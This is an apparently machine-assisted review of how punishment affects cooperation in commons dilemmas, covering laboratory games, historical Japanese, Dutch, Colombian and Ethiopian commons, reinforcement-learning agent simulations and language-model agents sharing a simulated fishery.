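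In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players had, but lowered net earnings from 71 to 63 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. In the second wave, net earnings fell from 72 to 68 percent, a difference that could more easily be due to chance. The effect varied widely between designs. In the worst of the 20 new designs, punishment reduced net earnings from 72 to 40 percent, and in the best it raised them from 63 to 81 percent. Those extremes probably exaggerate the true range, because only about a third of the variation between designs reflected real differences in the effect of punishment, and the rest was noise from small samples.

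The researchers fitted a statistical model to the first wave and used it to predict net earnings under punishment in the second. The model explained about half the variation. None of the 553 people who tried the same task did better, and the 53 academics among them did no better on average than the 500 laypeople.

The researchers then scrambled the information about one feature at a time to see how much the model relied on it. Scrambling whether players could chat increased the model's errors by 60 percent, over three times as much as scrambling any other feature. Punishment consistently helped groups more when they could chat. The option to reward others also helped consistently, though it mattered much less. Longer games helped only if players could chat, and helped less if they could see one another's earnings.

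That last result doesn't fit easily with the 50-round games of Gächter, Renner and Sefton, where groups benefited from punishment without any chat. The longest games here had 30 rounds, and many had larger groups, so a benefit that takes a long time to appear in a small group could have been missed. Still, the result means that a longer game is not a dependable substitute for talking.

The ratio of fine to fee is central to the theory but barely improved the model. This may be because the ratio matters little once players can afford to punish, or because the model was fitted to accidental patterns in the first wave. Either way, the result is not good evidence that a commons needs no minimum fine.

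### From giving to taking

Some of these findings should carry over to resource extraction. In the public goods games, players who could punish saw each person's contribution accurately and at no cost, and they could respond before the next round. Many extraction experiments share these features, as do some digital systems that log every user's requests. The findings are less relevant to a commons where users have to guess who took what. In public goods games with unreliable information about contributions, punishment raised contributions only modestly and lowered net earnings.

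The benefit of repeated interaction also carries over from public goods games to commons dilemmas. In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, fixed groups cooperated much more than reshuffled ones. A commons user who expects to meet the same people again likewise has a reason to respond to a fine.

Taking does not seem to be an obstacle in itself, as Kingsley's matched games suggested. In some of the *Integrative Experiments* games, the tokens started in the fund and players decided how many to withdraw. This setup made punishment more effective when players could withdraw any amount, but less effective when they had to withdraw everything or nothing. Players could not withdraw more than their own original tokens, though, so these were still contribution games with a different starting point.

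Unlike most commons, public goods games have an obvious fair share, which is everything a player has. A rule like the one Ertan and colleagues' groups adopted can only push contributions toward that limit. The equivalent rule in a commons would allow fines for anyone who takes more than average. If everyone responded by taking a little less than the average, the group would eventually take less than the optimum and waste part of the resource, so users would need to agree on a target first.

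Linear payoffs also make small offenses worth correcting. In the giving game, one 3-token fine cancels the gain from withholding 5 tokens. The fine costs the group 4 tokens and the withholding costs it 3 per round, so if the fine stops the withholding, the group recovers the cost within two rounds. Larger offenses need proportionally more fines, but the group recovers that cost just as quickly. In Kingsley's commons game, by contrast, recovering the cost of fines took far longer for small excesses than for large ones.

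Finally, a group in a public goods game gets a fresh endowment every round, so a bad start doesn't reduce what it can contribute later. The fixed groups in Fehr and Gächter's experiment lost money for three rounds while they learned that punishment was real, then began the fourth with the same number of tokens as before. In the hypothetical fishery described earlier, a stock of 500 tonnes regrows by 100 tonnes a year. If fishers there took three years to learn the same thing and caught 200 tonnes a year in the meantime, only about 180 tonnes would be left. Even if they then stopped fishing, the stock would take more than four years to recover.

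Punishment can add to the damage if it uses up what people need for the next round. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) give the example of hunters who punish a companion for not doing his share. The punishment leaves both sides weaker for the next day's hunt, so they catch less, eat less and grow weaker still. Since groups usually punish most at the beginning, these losses could cancel the long-run benefits that Gächter, Renner and Sefton found. But if groups don't punish, cooperation may break down anyway. A group that depends on a living stock therefore benefits more if users believe the threat of punishment before the first harvest, since establishing that threat by trial and error would do it more harm.

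## Evidence from real resource users

People who live off a shared resource punish one another, but rarely in the way laboratory players do. In the best-documented cases, they agree on fines in advance and appoint someone to watch the resource and collect the fines. It is much less clear how much these penalties helped the resource survive.

### Detectives on horseback

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom draws on Margaret McKean's research to describe three Japanese villages, Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka, that shared mountain forests and meadows. Villagers gathered timber, thatch, fodder and firewood, but only after the headman had opened the season for each product. The mountain was otherwise closed, so anyone found on it was obviously breaking the rules. Most villages hired "detectives" who patrolled every day on horseback in pairs. In others, the eligible men took turns patrolling.

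A detective who caught an occasional offender could demand cash and sake and keep both. The offender also lost the illegal harvest and had to pay the village a fine to get back any tools and horses. Fines ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on how serious the offense was and how readily the offender made amends. In the worst cases, the village ostracized or banished the offender.

A detective in Hirano came upon thirty intruders, including the heads of leading households. They were cutting poles for their vegetable trellises before opening day because they thought the headman had set it too late to save their crops. The village still fined them, but asked for a donation to the school instead of sake.

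Ostrom gives no amounts for the Japanese fines, but some Dutch rulebooks list theirs. In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) quote a 1621 rule in which the commoners of Exel agreed to count everyone's sheep each September. Anyone over their limit paid 6 stuivers (a small coin) per extra sheep the first time and 12 the second time, and the commoners left the third fine undecided. Because the fine grew with the number of extra sheep, it could deter large excesses better than a small flat fine.

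The commoners of Raalterwoold also dealt with second-order free riding. In 1704 they set a fine of 2 gold guilders for grazing sheep or cutting sods inside a marked area. Sworn members who failed to report an offense owed four times as much.

### Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom identified eight features that long-lasting commons tended to share, which she called design principles:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
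- The rules for using and maintaining it suit local conditions.
- Most people who live under the rules can help change them.
- Monitors watch the resource and its users, and are either users themselves or accountable to them.
- Sanctions are graduated, with larger penalties for repeated or more serious violations.
- Users have a quick, cheap way to settle disputes.
- Governments let the users organize themselves.
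- Large systems have several layers of organization, with small groups inside bigger ones.

Only two of the eight design principles concern monitoring and punishment. In the Japanese villages, the detectives' pay also solved much of the problem of who would bear the burden of punishing. By the definitions used earlier, hired detectives are closer to an authority than to peers, although the villagers controlled them.

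A small first fine may serve as a kind of insurance as well as a warning. The Economic History Society's *Water Theft As Social Insurance* describes farmers in southeastern Spain between 1851 and 1948 who had to buy irrigation water at auction. After a bad shock, some could not afford to bid and might steal water to save their fruit trees. The study argues that tolerating some of these thefts could make the community better off. If so, a low fine with few offenses doesn't necessarily mean that small fines deter people well. The village may have wanted desperate farmers to take the water and pay the fine, much as Hirano went easy on people who were about to lose their vegetables.

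### Weak outside fines in Colombia

Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, tested a rule from outside the group. They recruited 112 people from areas of Colombia where villagers depend on local forests or mangroves. In groups of eight, each person chose how many months a year, from zero to eight, to spend collecting firewood. More collecting meant more soil erosion and dirtier water for everyone. The group would earn the most if each person spent one month, but the Nash equilibrium was six months, at which people would earn only 24 percent as much.

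After 8 to 11 rounds without talking, nine groups could talk for three minutes before each round. The other five groups still could not talk, but each player now had a quota of one month. In each round, there was a 50 percent chance that a monitor would inspect one of the eight players, who then paid 100 pesos for each month over the quota. The expected fine was only 6.25 pesos per extra month, too little to make a selfish player comply fully. It should still have lowered the equilibrium from six months to five and raised expected equilibrium earnings by 73 percent.

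Before the quota, villagers collected for about 4.3 months on average, already less than the equilibrium prediction for selfish players. Average collection time fell to 2.6 months in the first three rounds under the quota but was back to 4.1 months in the last three. Earnings rose from 403 pesos a round just before the quota to 537 at first, then fell to 366. Groups that could talk collected for 3.5 months and earned 471 pesos a round, and their gains lasted.

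Cardenas and colleagues conclude that the quota crowded out voluntary restraint. They measured restraint as the gap between what a person took and what would have earned that person the most, given the others' choices. A fine lowers the most profitable amount, so villagers who still took as much as before counted as less restrained. The gap shrank from 3.5 months before the quota to 1.7 at the end, and in four of the five groups it was close to zero.

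But the harm appeared only late in the game. Over all nine rounds the researchers analyzed, earnings averaged 449 pesos under the quota, compared with 377 before it. Earnings in the fifth group also rose, reaching 641 pesos a round by the end, almost the maximum, while those in the other four fell from 373 to 296.

How villagers thought about risk may also explain part of the measured loss of restraint. If they came to ignore a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection, they would look more selfish by this measure without caring any less about their neighbors. But this can't be the whole explanation, because average collecting stayed about the same while one group nearly stopped overusing the forest, so the other four must have collected more than before.

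A second Colombian experiment found no crowding out. *Does Government Regulation Complement Existing Community Efforts to Support Cooperation?*, by Lopez, Murphy and colleagues, describes an experiment with 240 people, mostly women who gather a mollusk called piangua in the mangroves. Groups of five played a contribution game about cleaning the mangroves. In some sessions, a player could pay 3 tokens to take 5 from one other person. In others, paying the same fee only sent that person a picture of an unhappy face.

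Contributions were only about one token lower, out of 25, with unhappy faces than with fines. With fines, players contributed 62 percent of their tokens in the first three rounds and 66 percent in the last three. No group played without sanctions, so the experiment can't show how much either sanction raised contributions.

After ten rounds, the researchers added an outside rule that everyone had to contribute everything, and they checked one of the five players at random each round. Together with the players' own sanctions, the rule brought contributions close to 100 percent. It helped even when the fine was only one token for each token withheld, which meant that a player gained 0.6 tokens by withholding one and faced an expected fine of 0.2. Players punished one another less than before and earned more.

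Both outside rules had weak formal penalties, so the strength of the fine doesn't explain the opposite results. One likely reason is that the mollusk gatherers could add their own disapproval to the official penalty. They also learned exactly what an inspected person had contributed, whereas the firewood players learned who had been inspected but not whether that person had broken the quota. The games also differed in that one involved giving and the other taking. In a third study, which Lopez and colleagues summarize, Velez and coauthors combined outside rules with discussion in three Colombian fishing areas. The rules sometimes helped, sometimes did harm and sometimes made no difference.

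### Patrols and forest condition in Ethiopia

The Colombian players were real resource users, but the researchers measured only what they did in a game. In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) also measured the condition of the forests used by 49 forest user groups in Ethiopia. They used a public goods game to identify conditional cooperators, people who give more when others give more, and a survey to record how much costly monitoring members did.

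The share of conditional cooperators varied widely between groups, and groups with more of them managed their forests better. The researchers identify monitoring as a key way conditional cooperators enforced cooperation. This evidence is more direct than a laboratory game can provide, but it is still correlational. A healthy forest might make people more cooperative or give them more reason to guard it.

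Rustagi's later work makes that explanation less likely. *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management* reports that groups with both formal rules and cooperative values had the best forests, and that neither was enough alone. The benefit appeared among young broadleaf trees, which cattle eat, and was largest for the species most vulnerable to browsing, but it did not appear among conifers, which cattle avoid. If the successful groups just had better soil or more rain, the conifers should probably have done better too.

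A patrol can deter people without punishing anyone, though, so monitoring is not the same as fining. Kosfeld and Rustagi studied punishment more directly in *Leader Punishment and Cooperation in Groups* (2015), in which the leaders of Ethiopian forest groups could punish members in an experiment. Groups had better forests if their leaders punished in ways that promoted equality and efficiency, and worse ones if their leaders punished indiscriminately.

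### Guala's objection

In *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012), the philosopher Francesco Guala accepted that many people will pay to punish a free rider in an experiment, but he doubted that this willingness sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. He reviewed anthropological and historical work and found no evidence that small egalitarian societies enforce cooperation through individuals who punish at a loss to themselves. Their members mostly use responses that demand little of the punisher, such as gossip, ridicule and avoidance. Where penalties are severe, people usually coordinate them in ways that reduce the burden on each punisher.

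The Japanese detectives fit this description well, since they acted for the village and received sake. The unhappy faces in Colombia also suggest that disapproval can have much of the effect of a fine, although players had to pay to express it.

Ostrom mostly agreed in her published reply. She wrote that her research had found that users do better when they agree on their own rules and back them with graduated sanctions, and that it had never presented punishment alone as the solution. That matches her laboratory results, in which fines worked best when the group had talked first or chosen the fines itself.

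Samuel Bowles, Robert Boyd and coauthors disagreed more directly in *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly* (2012). They argued that experiments are meant to reveal motives, not reproduce village life, and that coordinated punishment can still be quite costly for the punishers. On this view, someone who joins nine neighbors in confronting a cattle thief still takes a risk for the group. In *Strong reciprocity is real*, his answer to his critics, Guala claimed more narrowly that nobody had shown that costly punishment sustains cooperation outside the laboratory when the punishers act without coordination. Both sides accept that coordinated punishment exists, so Guala's narrower claim leaves them much less to disagree about.

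Simon Gächter argued that effective punishment should be rare. If everyone expects a fine for overgrazing, few people overgraze and a visiting anthropologist sees no fines. The 50-round laboratory games described earlier support this point, but it also makes the claim harder to test, because a village without visible punishment could have a credible threat or no threat at all. Monitoring is easier to study because people have to keep doing it even when nobody breaks the rules, so the Ethiopian evidence is more useful here than a count of fines would be.

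### Seven centuries of rulebooks

De Moor and colleagues analyzed rules from 24 commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England to examine whether long-lived commons relied on written penalties.

| | Netherlands | Spain | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons studied | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules with a sanction attached | 42% | 45% | 79% |
| Graduated sanctions | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Sanctions that varied with the offender or circumstances | 1% | 27% | 0% |

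More than half the Dutch and Spanish rules had no penalty attached. Graduated sanctions like those at Exel were rare, although they are among the best known of Ostrom's principles. Spanish commoners more often varied the penalty by who had committed the offense or by circumstances such as whether it happened at night.

De Moor and colleagues suggest that self-government explains the difference. Dutch and Spanish users had more control over their rules than English commoners, who worked through manorial courts, and so may have felt more responsible for following them without the threat of punishment. This is plausible, but the three countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish it.

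Forsman, De Moor and colleagues (2021) found that Dutch commoners made sanctioning rules more often in the first half of a common's life than in the second. They infer that sanctions may have helped establish the commons but were not the key to their long survival.

Farjam, de Moor and colleagues (2020), in *Shared patterns in long-term dynamics of commons as institutions for collective action*, examined almost 3,800 regulatory activities in 18 commons over seven centuries and found that rule-making was especially active at the start. Another possible reading, then, is that a fine commoners adopted in 1620 still deterred people in 1720 without anyone writing it down again. The rulebooks also leave out gossip, scolding and other informal punishment, the sanctions that Guala thinks matter most.

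### Missing failures and bundled rules

The historical commons in these studies all lasted a long time, which makes it hard to tell what helped them last. If 80 percent of surviving commons had graduated fines, but 80 percent of failed ones did too, the fines made no difference to survival. Historians seldom know the figure for failed commons, because a group that collapsed after a few years was less likely to leave a rulebook.

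The evidence from Japan may leave out some failures. McKean had not found a Japanese commons that suffered ecological destruction while it was still a commons. But village-managed common land had shrunk from about 12 million hectares to 3 million, as many villages sold, leased or divided theirs. If a village did so because its land was already deteriorating, that case would not count as a failed commons.

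Ostrom studied successful, fragile and failed cases, and found fewer of the design principles in the fragile and failed ones. This is better than looking only at successes, but she still relied on other people's case studies. Garrido (2011) objects that her information on Spanish irrigation came from writers who defended its democratic character or held that irrigators could change their own rules. He writes that most Spanish experts disagree with those views.

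Even accurate case studies can't isolate the effect of punishment, because successful groups usually combine it with other measures. The Japanese villages fined intruders, but they also limited harvest dates, divided winter fodder by lottery and required every household to help with maintenance. Ostrom cites a study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal in which farmers using mud, rocks and timber got better yields than agencies with concrete and iron headworks. The two kinds of system differed in who made the rules, who did the repairs and who knew the land, so it's unclear how much enforcement contributed to the yields. To measure that, researchers would need to change the sanctions in some working commons and leave the other rules alone, which few communities would allow.

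## Simulated agents that learn by trial and error

Computer scientists discussed programs that overuse a shared resource long before language-model agents existed. Turner (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons and Distributed AI Systems*, argued that the tragedy Hardin described would also arise when artificial agents share a resource near its capacity. Turner discussed remedies including conventions, privatization, and Hardin's mutually agreed coercion. According to *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, even programs built to serve one overall goal can face such dilemmas, because each acts on local information that may be late or uncertain.

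Early simulations of commons experiments copied what people had done. Peter Deadman's simulated players, for example, reproduced the pulsing yields of the Indiana groups. *Simulating Common Pool Resource Management Experiments with Adaptive Agents* (Deadman, Schlager and Gimblett, 2000) describes a version in which each player had a set of rules of thumb and used whichever seemed to be earning the most. But the players could choose only among rules that the researchers had written.

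Reinforcement learning removes that restriction. An agent starts by acting more or less at random and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens. Training gradually adjusts the agent's neural network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. When several agents learn at once, the best policy for each changes as the others' policies change.

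### Harvesting apples on a grid

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put twelve such agents on a grid much like the one Janssen, Holahan and colleagues had built for people. The agents earn reward only by collecting apples, and whether an apple grows back depends on how many others remain within two squares.

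| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 |

Agents that strip a patch bare therefore destroy it until the episode ends after 1,000 steps and the whole grid resets.

Agents can also fire a beam that removes a rival from the grid for 25 steps. There is no fee for firing and no fine for being hit, so the agent that fires loses only the time it spends chasing and aiming, and the target loses only the chance to collect apples while it is away.

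Perolat and colleagues tracked the group with four measures. Efficiency is the total reward per step. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it equals 1 if every agent collects the same amount. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest over the whole episode would score about 500, and one that stopped halfway would score about 250. Peace is the average number of agents not temporarily removed from the game.

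Over several thousand episodes, the group went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful, mainly because the agents were bad at finding them. Using the beam brought the agents no benefit, so they learned not to use it. They then became good enough at harvesting to deplete the stock, sometimes by the middle of the episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

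The recovery began around episode 1,500. Agents learned that removing a rival when apples were scarce left more for them, and they later removed rivals when apples were more plentiful too. Peace declined, but efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their starting levels. When the researchers disabled the beam, sustainability ended up considerably lower.

A single agent with a small grid to itself learned to harvest sustainably, even though it valued an apple 100 steps in the future at only 37 percent of one now. The collapse was therefore not just a failure to learn or to value later rewards. Adding other harvesters made the difference, as it does in the fish war model.

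The recovery is less encouraging for real resources, because a fishery might not survive its first collapse. Between episodes 900 and 1,500, the agents could ruin the stock hundreds of times because they got a new one each time.

### Punishment or rivalry

The agents were competing rather than punishing, because removing a rival let an agent take the apples the rival would have taken. They were also poorly equipped to punish, because all rivals looked the same to them and they chose each action from the current image alone. They therefore could not target a particular rival for an earlier offense.

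The beam preserved the stock by reducing the number of agents harvesting at any moment. Under the formula for the eight-user game, cutting the number of users from twelve to six raises their combined return from 28 to 49 percent of the maximum, even if each user remains just as selfish.

Removing rivals can also create something like private property. When Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents use the beam, that agent kept the others out of a small territory and generally maintained a healthy stock there. The other eleven depleted most of the remaining area and earned less.

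When every agent had a beam, the division of rewards depended on the map's walls. On maps divided into regions with a single entrance, the first agent to learn how to guard a region took most of the rewards for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded if the regions were equally rich, but the other agents never caught up if one region was richer than the rest. On maps with more entrances or no interior walls, the first agent to learn gained no lasting advantage. Agents could therefore preserve a stock by excluding others, but they shared the harvest more unequally where exclusion was easier.

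Selfish agents also used the beam more than was good for the group. Perolat and colleagues compared policies that used the beam with policies that did not, and found that an individual agent always earned more by using it. The Nash equilibrium is therefore for every agent to use it, but average earnings were highest when seven agents did not.

### One envious agent in five

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) replaced this beam with a fine. Five agents harvested apples worth 1 point each, under a similar regrowth rule. Each fine took 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target, but the target stayed on the grid, so the sender no longer gained a temporary monopoly. Agents that learned only from their own points failed to sustain the apples, even though they could fine one another. This fits the prediction that selfish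 users will leave the punishing to others.

The researchers gave some agents an aversion to inequality, using the same kind of formula as Falk and colleagues. One type lost reward whenever others had recently earned more than it had, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy. The other type lost reward when it had earned more than the others, as a simple model of guilt. With the weight that worked best, an envious agent lost 5 points of reward at every step if its recent earnings were one point behind each of the other four agents. This made it well worth giving up 1 point to take 50 from a rival.

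One envious agent among the five was enough to sustain the apples. Guilt helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it. In a second game, where apples grew only if agents cleaned a polluted water supply, guilt helped and envy did not. A fine can discourage an agent from taking too much, but it does little to make cleaning more attractive. This is another reason to be careful when applying results from contribution games to a commons.

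Each fine used to sustain the apples destroyed 51 points, as much as the group earned from 51 apples. The group still did better than the selfish agents, but Hughes and colleagues call the cooperation "grossly inefficient" because fines consumed so much of the harvest. They compare this with how people behave in laboratory games, and it does resemble the gap between gross and net payoffs in the Indiana experiments.

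When the researchers delayed the envy signal, effective policing did not develop. Depletion harms a greedy agent only much later, so the agent has trouble connecting the harm to what it did. A prompt fine is easier to connect to the behavior. In these simulations, a fine can therefore help an agent learn which behavior to avoid, as well as make that behavior less profitable.

### Learning to enforce a rule

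The envious agents responded to differences in earnings and had no shared rule about how much an agent could take. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that had to learn to enforce and obey a rule supplied by the researchers. Eight agents at a time foraged among 24 kinds of berry, one of them poisonous. Agents normally earned 4 points per berry, but an agent that ate the poisonous kind earned only 1 point per berry, starting 100 steps later. Berries grew back quickly, so this was not a commons dilemma. The difficulty was connecting the poison with its delayed effect.

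In one condition, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent by changing the color the other agents saw. An agent that punished a marked agent gained a net 15 points, and the target lost 35. Punishing an unmarked agent also took 35 points from the target, but the punisher lost 20. The agents learned to avoid the berry only when this taboo was in place, and only after they had become skilled at punishing marked agents.

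In another condition, the researchers also made a harmless berry taboo. Agents with this extra rule got better at avoiding the poison and were less likely to relapse into punishing agents that had done nothing wrong. Their total reward was higher only in the middle of training, and across 30 populations the difference remained significant in two of the ten stages after a correction for multiple comparisons. In the published version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) attribute the benefit to practice, because a second taboo gives agents more opportunities to learn how to enforce rules, and they can apply that skill to the rule against the poison.

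This is evidence about how agents learn to enforce rules, but it is little evidence about whether they would do so at a loss to themselves. Agents gained from punishing an offender, as Casari and Plott's inspectors did, so they had little reason to leave it to others. The group still lost 20 points for each correct punishment and 55 for each mistaken one.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues made the agents work out the rule as well. Each agent observed every sanction in the group, including those between other agents, and used them to train a second network that predicted which behavior the group would punish. The agent got a bonus for punishing behavior that this network predicted the group would disapprove of, and a penalty twice as large for punishing any other behavior.

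Vinitsky and colleagues compared these agents with ordinary learners in two games about contributing work. In one, berries grew faster if agents planted mostly one color. In the other, apples grew only if agents concentrated on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. Groups that learned from public sanctions earned more in both games, even when their earnings included losses from punishment and excluded the bonus. Over 20 runs of the planting game, the most common color eventually filled more than half the berry patches on average.

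The amount of punishment was about the same in the planting game and higher in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from how the agents used punishment. Groups did not always reach the best outcome, however. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from other colors, and the other half got twice as much from green, yet some groups settled on blue. If agents happened to plant blue early on and punished those that did not, the second network learned to treat blue as the rule.

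Agents that learned only from the sanctions they observed themselves did better than ordinary learners but not as well as those that saw every sanction. This suggests that publishing sanctions can make them more useful, because an agent can learn from another agent's punishment. A research agenda published by the Knight First Amendment Institute calls for AI systems that can similarly detect social sanctions, work out which behavior caused them, and adjust.

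Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop the second network from learning after a set time, because otherwise the group's earnings rose early and then fell. One explanation they offer is that once agents stopped misbehaving, the network no longer received examples of what the group punished and lost the rule it had learned. Gächter's argument that effective punishment should be rare may therefore not hold for agents that keep learning, unless they also keep a record of past offenses.

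### Testing a learned policy on people

Simulations are useful for studying mechanisms because researchers can remove the beam, delay the envy signal or hide the sanctions while keeping everything else the same. They are much weaker evidence about deployed AI agents. The agents in these studies learned a single game from scratch, over thousands of episodes, with rewards that the researchers chose. They also could not bargain or make promises, which is what helped people most in the extraction experiments. A language-model agent has already been trained on human text, follows written instructions, and can often send messages to the others. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes learned policies in harvesting games from the behavior of language-model agents.

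In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a simulated result carries over to human players. They first trained neural networks to imitate people in a resource game, then trained another program to manage the resource for these virtual players, and finally let it manage the resource for real people.

The game starts with a pool of 200 units. Each round, the manager divides some or all of the pool among four players, who decide how much to return and keep the rest as earnings. Whatever they return grows by 40 percent, but the pool cannot exceed 200 units, and the game ends if it reaches zero. If the manager hands out all 200 units, the players can together keep 57 each round without shrinking the pool. By the fourth round, this earns the group more than keeping all 200 units at once. Each player would still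 earn more in the current round by returning nothing.

People earned about 150 percent more under the trained manager than under the best of three simple policies, which gave each player a share proportional to what that player had returned in the previous round. The proportional policy permanently excluded anyone who returned nothing. Sixty percent of its games lasted all 40 rounds, but none of those still had all four players at the end. Under the trained manager, 65 percent of games lasted all 40 rounds, and 55 percent of those still had all four players. Most of the gain therefore probably came from keeping people in the game.

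The manager typically cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. This sanction wastes less than a fine, which destroys earnings, because the units the manager withholds stay in the pool for later. A short exclusion also lets the player start contributing again. The manager was harsher when the pool was low and shared more equally when it was nearly full.

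The players had no way to punish one another, so the result is evidence for a well-designed authority, not for peer sanctioning. Koster and colleagues also note that the manager in effect sets quotas on how much players can take from the pool, which makes the problem easier than in an ordinary commons.

The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitates the trained manager. It divides part of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to past returns, and the equal part becomes large only when the pool is almost full. At 180 units, for example, it divides only about 10 percent equally. In the first comparison, people's earnings did not differ significantly between the simple rule and the trained manager. People later earned somewhat more under a retrained manager, but they found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again.

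## Language-model agents extracting from a shared stock without sanctions

Perolat and colleagues' agents had to harvest every apple on their grid hundreds of times before they learned to leave some. A language-model agent can read the rules before its first harvest, and its training text almost certainly included Hardin's example of the overgrazed pasture, but these advantages helped the models of 2024 less than one might expect.

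### GovSim

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that several later studies have reused. In its fishing scenario, five agents running the same language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to that limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses for good. After each harvest, the agents learn what everyone caught and can discuss it. A run lasts 12 months, and the prompt gives each agent the goal of maximizing its own long-run income. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for shepherds who share a pasture and factory owners who pollute a river.

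The group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, which gives each agent 120 tons over the year. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20 tons. The table shows how often the resource lasted all 12 months in five runs of each scenario.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 47% |
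| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

No other model sustained any of the resources for a full year, and most exhausted them in the first month. But survival alone can overstate how well a group managed a resource. GPT-4o's agents never exhausted the lake's fish, but they caught only 59 percent of what it could have supplied, while GPT-4-turbo's caught 91 percent.

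These failures are more surprising than overuse in the Indiana game, because the lake regrows so fast. If the other four agents keep to 10 tons each, an agent that takes one extra ton from a full lake has to take two fewer the next month to refill it. Until the last month, taking extra benefits an agent only if the others are about to empty the lake anyway. The agents mainly needed to understand this arithmetic and trust one another to keep to 10 tons.

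Many models got the arithmetic of sustainable harvesting wrong. When Piatti and colleagues asked them to choose a harvest alone, even the best chose a sustainable amount only about 30 percent of the time. Models that did better on this test also kept the resource going much longer in the simulation.

Piatti and colleagues report 22 percent more overuse when they removed the monthly discussion for the four models with the highest survival rates. With discussion, the agents mostly agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level. Unlike the Indiana players, they seldom scolded one another. GPT-4-turbo, which sorted the messages for the researchers, put about 1 percent of them in the category covering excuses and punishment.

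Talk was less effective against an agent that didn't care about the resource. In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer joined them. The newcomer was prompted to want only to make money and not to care if the lake ended up without fish. Survival fell from 53 to 33 percent across the three scenarios, although in one example run the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

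### A reminder about everyone acting alike

Piatti and colleagues also tested universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a statement to each agent's memory that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. On average, the resource lasted four months longer with this statement, and each agent collected 29 more units.

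The reminder's effect varied greatly between models and scenarios. Without it, Llama-3-70B exhausted every resource in the first month. With it, the model sustained the fishery and the river in every run but still exhausted the pasture in the first month. GPT-4o with the reminder sustained all three resources in every run, and its fish catch rose from 59 to 98 percent of the maximum.

This is weaker evidence for moral reasoning than it seems, because the reminder also states the sustainable amount, so a model that couldn't calculate the limit no longer had to. Separating the two effects would require giving some agents only the number and others only the question. Information alone affected people only briefly in Moir's experiment, but those players had a stronger temptation to cheat than GovSim's agents do.

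A learning program can follow the principle literally. *Kant-Q* (2026) describes one that learns a single action for all the agents in the GovSim fishery, and every agent then catches the full 120 tons. Because they all take the same action, no agent holds back while others overfish, an assurance that agents choosing separately lack.

### Newer models on the same lake

Newer models do better on average, but not reliably. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran eight of them in a version of the fishery where each agent needs seven units of fish a round. An agent that falls short and has no savings is permanently out of the game. The agents can talk, and the table covers the runs in which they could not make binding rules. Each model had five runs, and a full lake could supply 50 units a round to agents who together needed 35.

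| Model | All five agents survived | Lake lasted 12 rounds with at least one agent | Catch as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 80% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% | 92% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60% | 100% | 88% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 60% | 80% | 87% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 60% | 56% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 100% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 22% |

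Haiku's agents overfished in every round until the lake collapsed in the second or third. Mistral Large's agents never overfished, but on average more than three of the five starved, even though the lake could have fed all five. GPT-5.4 Mini's agents took exactly 70 percent of the sustainable catch, which is what a group gets if each agent takes only the seven units it needs. Taking only that much is safe, but it leaves the other 30 percent unused.

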